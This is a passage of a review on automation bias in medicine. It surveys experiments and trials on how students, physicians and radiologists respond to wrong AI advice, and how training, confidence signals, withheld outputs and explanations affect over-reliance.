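Most remedies for automation bias try to get people to look at the underlying evidence, but an earlier experiment in the same 2012 paper shows that this may not be enough. Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault without help, and the other three had an aid. The researchers warned all the students with an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that last fault correctly. Of the 42 with one, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis.

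Eleven of those 18 had opened all the information they needed to recognize that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

In the 88-student experiment, the researchers followed this up by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what the instruments had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, five had opened all the necessary information, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and count it as a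 third cause of commission errors, alongside failing to check and knowingly setting aside contrary evidence. In Bahner's experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had also opened everything they needed.

This finding counts against some governance measures and some interface controls. Of the 18 students who made the error, 11 would have satisfied a rule that clinicians must open the scan before accepting an AI output, or a hard stop in software that enforces the same rule. An audit of access logs would have classed those 11 as careful users. A control that makes the clinician enter a measurement or a reading has a better chance of working, because an inattentive glance at the scan is not enough to produce one. These experiments did not test such a control.

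The researchers did vary how much of the work the aid took over. One version only named the fault, a second also listed the repair steps, and a third carried them out once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. Respectively, 43%, 50% and 36% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the differences were not significant. With 14 students per version, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. But students using the third version did skip more of the checks when checking was laborious. Across all three versions, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks on the simplest faults and 91.1% on the hardest. Making a product's evidence quick to inspect may therefore lead users to check somewhat more, without extra training.

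Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft made worse decisions when an automated aid gave them wrong information. Their decisions suffered more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Whether a product gives recommendations or only descriptions can therefore affect how badly its errors mislead people, although the Berlin experiment found no such difference in commission errors.

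### Accountability, imposed and felt

Clinical governance normally assigns responsibility to named people, and it seems reasonable to expect people to check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. The first reports were encouraging. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tried accountability as a remedy with two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their performance showed significantly less automation bias.

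That wording leaves open whether accountability came from the experimenters or from the participants themselves. Mosier, Skitka and Heers examined both kinds in professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and the researchers varied how far the pilots had to answer for their performance. These imposed demands had no significant effect. But pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

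The second finding is weaker evidence than the first. The experimenters decided who faced the imposed demands, so a difference between those groups could have been attributed to the demands. They did not assign the internalised attitude, and they looked for its effects only afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case persuading other pilots to say that they feel accountable would change nothing. Similarly, in Skitka's first student study, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more omission errors and more commission errors (correlations of 0.44 and 0.66), but this does not establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

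Writing a clinician's name beside an AI output may therefore settle who answers for an error without making the error less likely. A hospital may be able to build internalised accountability through its culture, its leadership and the way it treats staff who question a tool, but these experiments did not try to do so. Imposed accountability may also be stronger in a hospital than in a simulator, where mistakes don't put anyone's licence at risk. But professional pilots already work under that kind of threat in their jobs, and it had not removed their automation bias.

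Mosier and colleagues also noticed that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to remember cues that had not been there but that they would have expected. The Berlin students who reported a normal nitrogen flow made the same kind of mistake within moments of looking at it. A clinician who tells an incident review that the scan agreed with the AI may therefore be honest but wrong. The investigator would need the software's record of what it displayed, and a hospital can obtain that only if the vendor built the product to keep one.

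### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives the best-known answer, which is no. It finds that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

The experiments support this conclusion in the strict sense that no training eliminated the bias. After the most successful training in Skitka's study, students still followed 43% of the wrong directions. Two of the Berlin students who had experienced an early failure still accepted a second one. But Manzey evidently did not take the conclusion to mean that training is useless. In the 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues describe experiencing failures as a possibly effective countermeasure and cite the review when they recommend it for training.

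The effect of training depends largely on its content, so a single verdict on whether training works would overstate the effect of some kinds and understate that of others. Practice alone with a reliable aid mostly teaches people that the aid is right, which is how complacency develops. Ordering people to check had no clear effect in the flight simulator. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, and experiencing a specific failure reduced errors of the corresponding kind, at least for a short time.

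The review explains both complacency and automation bias mainly through attention, and finds that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once. If that is right, teaching people facts about AI addresses only part of the problem, because someone who knows that a tool can be wrong may still lack the attention to notice when it is. Other governance measures, such as fewer scans per radiologist or fewer interruptions, would then be among the better remedies, as would product features that draw attention to the cases that need it.

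These experiments don't show whether training can match a strong interface control, because none of them compared the two. A comparison would also have to measure whether training makes people reject more of the aid's correct advice, which neither Skitka nor the Berlin group reported. In the invented example of the 10,000 AI outputs, that effect determined whether a course did more good than harm.

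Checking was also unusually informative in the simulators, because their instruments were always right and, in the Berlin experiments, clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. An endocrinologist who doubts an AI flag on a thyroid nodule has only an ultrasound image, which may be ambiguous. Looking at it carefully may not resolve the disagreement, and deferring to the tool may sometimes be reasonable. Training that works by getting people to check the evidence should therefore help less where the evidence is harder to read.

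Errors were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. In the first study, Skitka's aid failed 12 times in a little over an hour, so students were often reminded that it was fallible. A clinician using a good AI tool may go for days without meeting an error. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of working with automation normally develop over months and years, while their experiments lasted only a few hours, and that they cannot tell how this affected the strength of their results. The participants had little at stake except course credit or, in the 2012 experiments, a payment of €70. They were also new to the task, whereas a doctor has years of practice at reading the evidence without a machine. Trials with physicians have since tested whether that experience is an advantage.

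## Trials of trained and experienced clinicians given wrong AI advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether experienced physicians with AI training would still follow wrong AI advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in NEJM AI.

### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

The 44 physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and evaluate the output critically. The trial's public registry entry, copied in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, had required only 10 hours, including hands-on practice.

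Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of fictitious patients. They could use their usual reference sources and, for every case, could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive a set with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six. Three physicians graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

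Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was also correct in more cases, 90.5% compared with 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the sound ones did no harm, a loss of 14 points over six cases means a loss of about 28 points on each case with a planted error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points on the affected cases. This rough estimate is closer to what a hospital needs to know, which is how a wrong answer affects a doctor who reads it.

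Twenty hours is more training than most hospitals could give to everyone who uses an AI tool, and it was not enough to protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. The result is also evidence against relying on another common governance measure, making the tool optional, because most physicians opened the recommendations even though they did not have to.

The training may still have helped. Every physician in the trial had taken a course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. Explaining automation bias cut commission errors among Skitka's students by about a third, and Qazi's result is compatible with a benefit of that size.

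The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether physicians given three wrong recommendations did worse than they would have without AI. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats findings from trials without the necessary comparison group as signals to follow up, not as demonstrated effects.

The 14 points would not carry over to a clinic either, because a clinic would soon stop using a tool that was wrong half the time. As in the simulators, such frequent errors also gave participants more chance to become suspicious than an accurate tool would.

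### The missing trial

To find out what a course adds, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take it or not, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. It would need four groups of about 44 physicians, rather than the two groups of 22 that Qazi and colleagues used, to measure how much a course reduces the loss as precisely as they measured the loss itself.

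Several studies come close to testing how trained, experienced clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They had noticed that it changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. Because all the students had heard the lecture, the study cannot show whether more than 26 would have become less accurate without it. Similarly, all 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had received AI training,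 and the trial randomised a feature of the display.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) examines practice at the diagnostic task itself, without a course on AI. Novices learning to diagnose cancer worked through 15 cases with an AI's classification shown. Their diagnoses diverged from the AI's much more when it was wrong (a mean of 0.756) than when it was right (0.138), and they kept a small benefit in 15 further cases without it. This fits the Berlin result that people learn more from working with a fallible aid than from hearing about one. It also suggests that some apparent protection against automation bias is skill at the diagnostic task.

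### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi's trial that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians just as wrong AI advice does. A junior doctor who hears from a respected specialist that a patient has pneumonia will probably diagnose pneumonia, whether or not the specialist is right. On this view, the trial measured how physicians respond to misleading information and found nothing specific to AI. The trial can't settle the point, because no group received the same planted errors attributed to a colleague.

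Even if the reply is correct, the errors are no less dangerous, because a software flaw recurs for every user, while a junior doctor can at least ask a specialist to explain their reasoning. But the comparison suggests a remedy: the reader and the AI tool could assess each case separately, as the two readers do in NHS breast screening.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argued that uniform scepticism is the wrong goal for training. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) supports this view. In that study, 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time when their first answer had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time when their first answer had been right. They therefore rejected correct advice at about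 the same rate as they accepted wrong advice, and a course that simply made them warier would have reduced the second error but increased the first.

These physicians judged the advice by whether it came with a supporting citation. Such a citation raised their adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77%, but it cut their resistance to wrong advice from 92% to 35%. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not address this. A course might, if it showed physicians wrong answers with genuine-looking support, because telling them only to check for a source would have misled them here.

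### If the AI is better than the physician

All of this assumes that a physician's review is worth having, which an August 2026 essay in JAMA disputes for a growing number of tasks. The essay, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, is about whether autonomous AI will outperform physicians aided by AI. Its main evidence, as Medical Economics describes it, is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than the person, though the combination improved on people alone when people were better than the AI.

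Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. People tend to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose skill, which would make their corrections less valuable over time. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030.

They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Some of the comparisons unfairly favor the AI. In one, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, so both have business interests at stake. These problems don't refute the argument, which depends only on AI being reliably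 better at a particular task, and AI has improved quickly since most of the studies were done.

The invented example of 10,000 AI outputs shows how little clinicians may improve on the tool. Alone, the tool would be wrong 500 times. The clinicians catch 200 of those errors but also reject 190 correct outputs. If they correct every error they catch and go wrong every time they reject a correct output, the total is 490 errors. A course that lowers their acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 45% reduces the total to 415 if they reject no more correct outputs than before. If the course also doubles their wrongful rejections, the total rises to 605, and patients would be better off with the unsupervised tool.

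Over-trust means accepting an AI output in a particular case despite available evidence that should have changed the physician's mind. For example, the patient may have mentioned something that never reached the software, or the summary may list a disease that appears nowhere in the hospital's letter. On this account, physicians need to learn what information the tool lacks. Siding with the AI more often than with oneself is not in itself over-trust, because a physician who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to a tool that is right 95% of the time, unless there is a particular reason to doubt it.

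In an earlier trial in Pakistan, also led by Qazi, the AI alone outscored the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

### The best case for training

That earlier trial is also the best evidence in favour of AI courses. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed physicians took 20 hours of training, including how to recognise AI errors. Researchers then randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4o with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. The group with GPT-4o took no longer over each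 case.

An earlier American trial with much the same design, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found that access made almost no difference. The paper described no AI course for any of them.

| | Goh and colleagues | 60-physician trial |
|---|---|---|
| Country and AI model | United States, GPT-4 | Pakistan, GPT-4o |
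| AI course beforehand | None described | 20 hours |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with conventional resources | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with AI as well | 76% | 71.4% |
| Score of the AI alone | 92% | About 83% |

Training may explain the difference. The American physicians gained two points from a tool that scored 92% by itself, possibly because they did not know how to use it or did not believe it. The trained physicians in Pakistan gained far more from a tool that scored lower on its cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also raises the possibility that AI support brings larger benefits with AI-literacy training.

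But the two trials differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether training helped. The physicians in Pakistan started from 42.6% and had much more room to improve, and even with AI they scored a little lower than the Americans did without it. They also had a newer model and more time. Goh and colleagues reported medians, while the Pakistani team reported means. Most importantly, the researchers in Pakistan trained everyone and randomised only access to AI, so the 27.5-point gain measures the effect of AI on trained physicians, not the effect of training.

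In Goh's data, physicians who used a chatbot more than once a month gained five points from GPT-4, while those who used one less often gained nothing. These results faintly suggest that experience with chatbots helps, but with so few physicians, both could easily be due to chance.

Still, the comparison shows that a good course could help in ways that a hard stop cannot. Software that blocks or withholds doubtful outputs protects patients from wrong advice, but it does not help a physician who ignores good advice or writes a poor prompt. Goh and colleagues suspected that prompt quality explained part of the gap between the AI's score and the physicians', and suggested training physicians to write prompts. They also suggested that organisations could instead build well-tested prompts into the software. So even here, an interface change is an alternative to the course, and it would reach physicians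 who never attended.

The two trials in Pakistan involved similar training courses. In the first, physicians with AI scored 11.5 points below the AI alone, so they must have missed or rejected some good advice. In the second, physicians accepted bad advice. Training may have reduced these problems, but it did not eliminate them.

### Clinical experience

Instead of relying on a course, a hospital might rely on senior staff, for example by letting only experienced radiologists work with an AI tool. Radiologists can learn from a course that the tool may be wrong, but years of reading scans may enable them to recognize its errors.

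Qualified staff seem to lose less accuracy than students when an AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the qualified radiographers. Each participant judged only three examinations, and the AI was right on just 12 of the 21 in the study, so the results are weak evidence of how staff would respond to a tool accurate enough to buy.

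*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper divide by experience among 20 radiology residents. Each resident was given 15 written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was wrong in about half of them. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% with a right estimate to 48% with a wrong one. The accuracy of fourth- and fifth-year residents hardly changed, from 90.7% with a right estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one.

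A 2023 experiment is less reassuring about seniority. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. Both studies used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is, so we can roughly compare how often readers chose the right category.

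| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, years 1–3 (2026) | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Residents, years 4–5 (2026) | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | Almost 80% | Under 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 82% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both studies, but radiologists with 15 years of experience lost far more accuracy than residents in their fourth or fifth year. The materials probably explain much of this. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the abnormality in an image, while the residents read a text that already described the finding, written by ChatGPT and edited by two radiologists. An advanced resident can apply a known rule to that description and see that the AI's estimate doesn't fit. Radiologists reading an image have no such description to check the AI against, and its suggestion can influence what they see.

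The 2026 study also had only ten residents in each group. The advanced residents had more years of training and had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so either could have protected them. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted any wrong answer that matched the AI's as automation bias, but some early residents would have made the same mistake without the AI. Even when the AI's estimate was correct, early residents put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS category.

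These studies mostly gave readers a wrong suggestion to follow. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026, on omission errors. Ten mammography readers interpreted the same cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. When the tool marked something harmless, they were less likely to raise a false alarm than when reading alone.

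Eye tracking recorded only slight changes in how the readers looked at the cancers they missed. Their gaze settled 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. The readers may have looked at the evidence without taking it in, like the Berlin students who opened the right readings but could not report them.

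The type of clinician and the task matter as well as seniority. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested a group of mainly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. It contrasts them with the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, who relied mostly on their own judgement when classifying skin images. Specialists working in their own field may therefore be at more risk of ignoring good advice than of following bad advice. Giving both groups the same course on scepticism might help the nurses but lead the dermatologists to ignore more good advice.

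### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

Experience should also help physicians notice over time that a tool is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians, who had practised for an average of 13 and 11 years. The physicians treated 60 simulated patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered.

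The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones. On average, each physician left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, which would mean six or seven fewer recoveries, compared with one or two fewer among the "high" patients. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians afterwards rated the drug 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

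In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, almost the same as for the drug that worked, when the correct answer was zero. They had enough evidence to tell that the drug did nothing, since each had, on average, left about 19 "low" patients untreated and seen about 13 of them recover.

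The AI accounts for only part of this, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Only the difference between the two ratings reflects the effect of the labels. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. That supports the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since wrong labels seem to mislead people regardless of their source.

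In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI reliable, or who liked AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did. Training that lowers physicians' opinion of AI might therefore not change their prescribing.

The task was artificial. A physician treating a real disease would know something about it and could compare the AI's label with the patient's history. The participants joined through an online survey platform and self-reported that they were doctors. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the AI, so participants had no reason to expect a bad classification. The experiment was easier than practice in one respect, because participants saw the outcome of every decision immediately. In a clinic, the outcome may take months to appear, and the patient may have moved to another doctor by then.

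It is also hard for one person to keep count of recoveries in four groups of patients while deciding what to do for the next patient. The 105 physicians in the first experiment saw 6,300 simulated patients in total, and anyone who pooled their records could have found that the labels predicted nothing. A hospital can do this counting for its staff if it records both the AI's output and the patient's outcome. Vinas and colleagues point instead to the order of events on the screen. Their physicians saw the label before making each decision, as clinicians usually do with real tools, and asking for the physician's own judgement first might have changed the result.

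## Trials of interface changes meant to reduce over-trust

Researchers have tested several design changes with clinicians. One is asking for the clinician's own judgement first, as Vinas and colleagues suggested. Others include confidence signals, withheld outputs and explanations.

### Confidence signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of a display that rates each AI recommendation. The trial randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. All of them judged six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown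 as a number and a traffic light.

The display averaged confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that figure and 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. Even a green light came with the standard warning that AI can make mistakes.

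Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or almost twice as large. The score covers all six cases. If the signals made no difference on the three with sound advice, they raised scores on the three with errors by about 15 points on average. In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points across six cases. If the errors in the new trial had a similar effect, the signals offset roughly half of it, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

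The trial required every participant to have at least 10 hours of AI training, so it measured what a design change adds to training. The result suggests that interface changes can still help after training. It can't show whether the cues would work without training, or whether a better course would have achieved the same gain. A direct comparison would need groups with training only, cues only, both and neither. One of the two cues was the tool's accuracy on medical tests, which a course could also teach. Because physicians saw both cues or neither, the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed.

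A recruitment experiment came closer to this four-group design. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants using an AI dashboard. They warned some participants that the system could make errors, reminded others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. They also varied how heavily the dashboard summarised the applicants' data. Participants warned about errors checked more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. People who saw the heavily summarised data spent less time on that part of the dashboard. Kupfer and colleagues recommended both warning users about errors and summarising the data less.

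### When the signal is wrong

A confidence signal is another automated output, and clinicians can over-trust it too. Errors were probably easier for the signal to detect in the trial than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers had inserted them and none of the three rating models had made them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might make some of the same ones because they were trained on much the same kind of text.

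In the invented example of 10,000 AI outputs, the benefit of a signal depends heavily on its accuracy. Without a signal, clinicians accept 300 of the 500 wrong outputs, or 60%. Suppose that a red light lowers acceptance of a wrong output to 30%, but a green light raises it to 80% because clinicians find it reassuring. If the light is red for 400 of the wrong outputs, clinicians accept 200 wrong outputs in total. If it is red for only 200, they accept 60 of those and 240 of the others, which is the same total as without a signal. If it is red for fewer than 200, they accept more wrong outputs than they would without it.

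False alarms are a separate problem. If a light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, about nine in ten red lights would mark wrong recommendations when half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial. If only 5% were wrong, the light would turn red for 400 wrong recommendations and 950 correct ones in every 10,000, so most red lights would be false alarms. Clinicians who discover this may stop paying attention to the light, as they do with other alerts that appear too often.

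### Withheld outputs

Selective prediction hides AI outputs that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians aren't tempted to follow them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 clinicians from nine US states, who were asked to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each needs a different treatment, and a patient can have several at once. An AI model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

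Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. The first group saw all the predictions, and the second saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The second group first had to confirm that this message expressed no opinion about the patient.

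The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Got treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding recovered five of the 12 points lost to the bad predictions. It eliminated nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, for example when a patient with pneumonia gets no antibiotics.

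This result undermines the common assumption in simulations of selective prediction that clinicians who get no output decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why withholding a prediction may itself make clinicians perform worse. Clinicians may take a missing prediction to mean that the condition is absent, even though they had confirmed that it does not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may come to mind more easily, so that a doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia gives less thought to heart failure.

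The software also had an advantage that no real product could have, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and, to make the task more realistic, a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden.

The results differed by profession and prior experience. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points when they saw bad predictions and recovered 13 when the predictions were withheld. Physicians lost 10 points and recovered only two. Clinicians who had used decision support software before recovered all nine points they lost, while those new to it recovered three of 12. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Still, the differences suggest that formal training in what a withheld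 output means could reduce the undertreatment, in which case this interface control needs training to work properly.

### Explanations

Explanations should help clinicians catch wrong advice when its reasoning is visibly weak, but they help less when checking that reasoning takes as much work as solving the case. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites research with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

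Khanna, Wang and colleagues (*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, 2025) tested explanations of AI advice with 257 medical students at a large teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read descriptions of 15 patients and, for each patient, divided 100 points among five possible drugs according to how likely each drug was to be the right choice. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw an explanation of the advice. Accuracy was the share of points given to the correct drug.

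Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the facts of the case and had no information about whether its answer was correct. Khanna and colleagues argue that this made the explanations equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. Students who saw an explanation also became more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

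Because the AI was usually right, explanations still raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall. If all mistakes were equally harmful, explanations would help on average, at these rates, with any tool that is right more than about 44% of the time. For a hospital using this tool, the mistakes that explanations encourage would have to be about three and a half times as harmful as the ones they prevent to cancel the benefit.

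The experiment also tested whether showing uncertainty would help. Half the students saw a single recommendation, while the others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. Without explanations, accuracy was almost the same in the two formats (68.1% and 67.7%). When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues think the probabilities left students unsure, and the explanation then swayed them towards the wrong drug.

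This result is compatible with the confidence-signal trial. GPT-4o supplied both the probabilities and the argument for its preferred option, whereas the traffic light drew partly on other models and had a colour for doubtful advice. A percentage beside a persuasive argument may be too weak a warning.

Results from students may not apply to experienced physicians. A larger study found that explanations affect people differently depending on their expertise. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) studied 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw an AI's diagnosis of a skin image alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model.

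Members of the public had to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The written explanations had the largest effects in both directions.

| Change in the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

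The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes this as resilience that grows with clinical experience. Xu thinks experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as evidence.

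That may be true, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. A physician who would have missed the disease anyway scores no worse after following a wrong suggestion. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that expertise protects people.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by about 26 points with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 18 with a written explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

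Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Average accuracy can rise even when clinicians make more mistakes on the cases where the AI is wrong, as the Wuhan results show.

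### Who goes first

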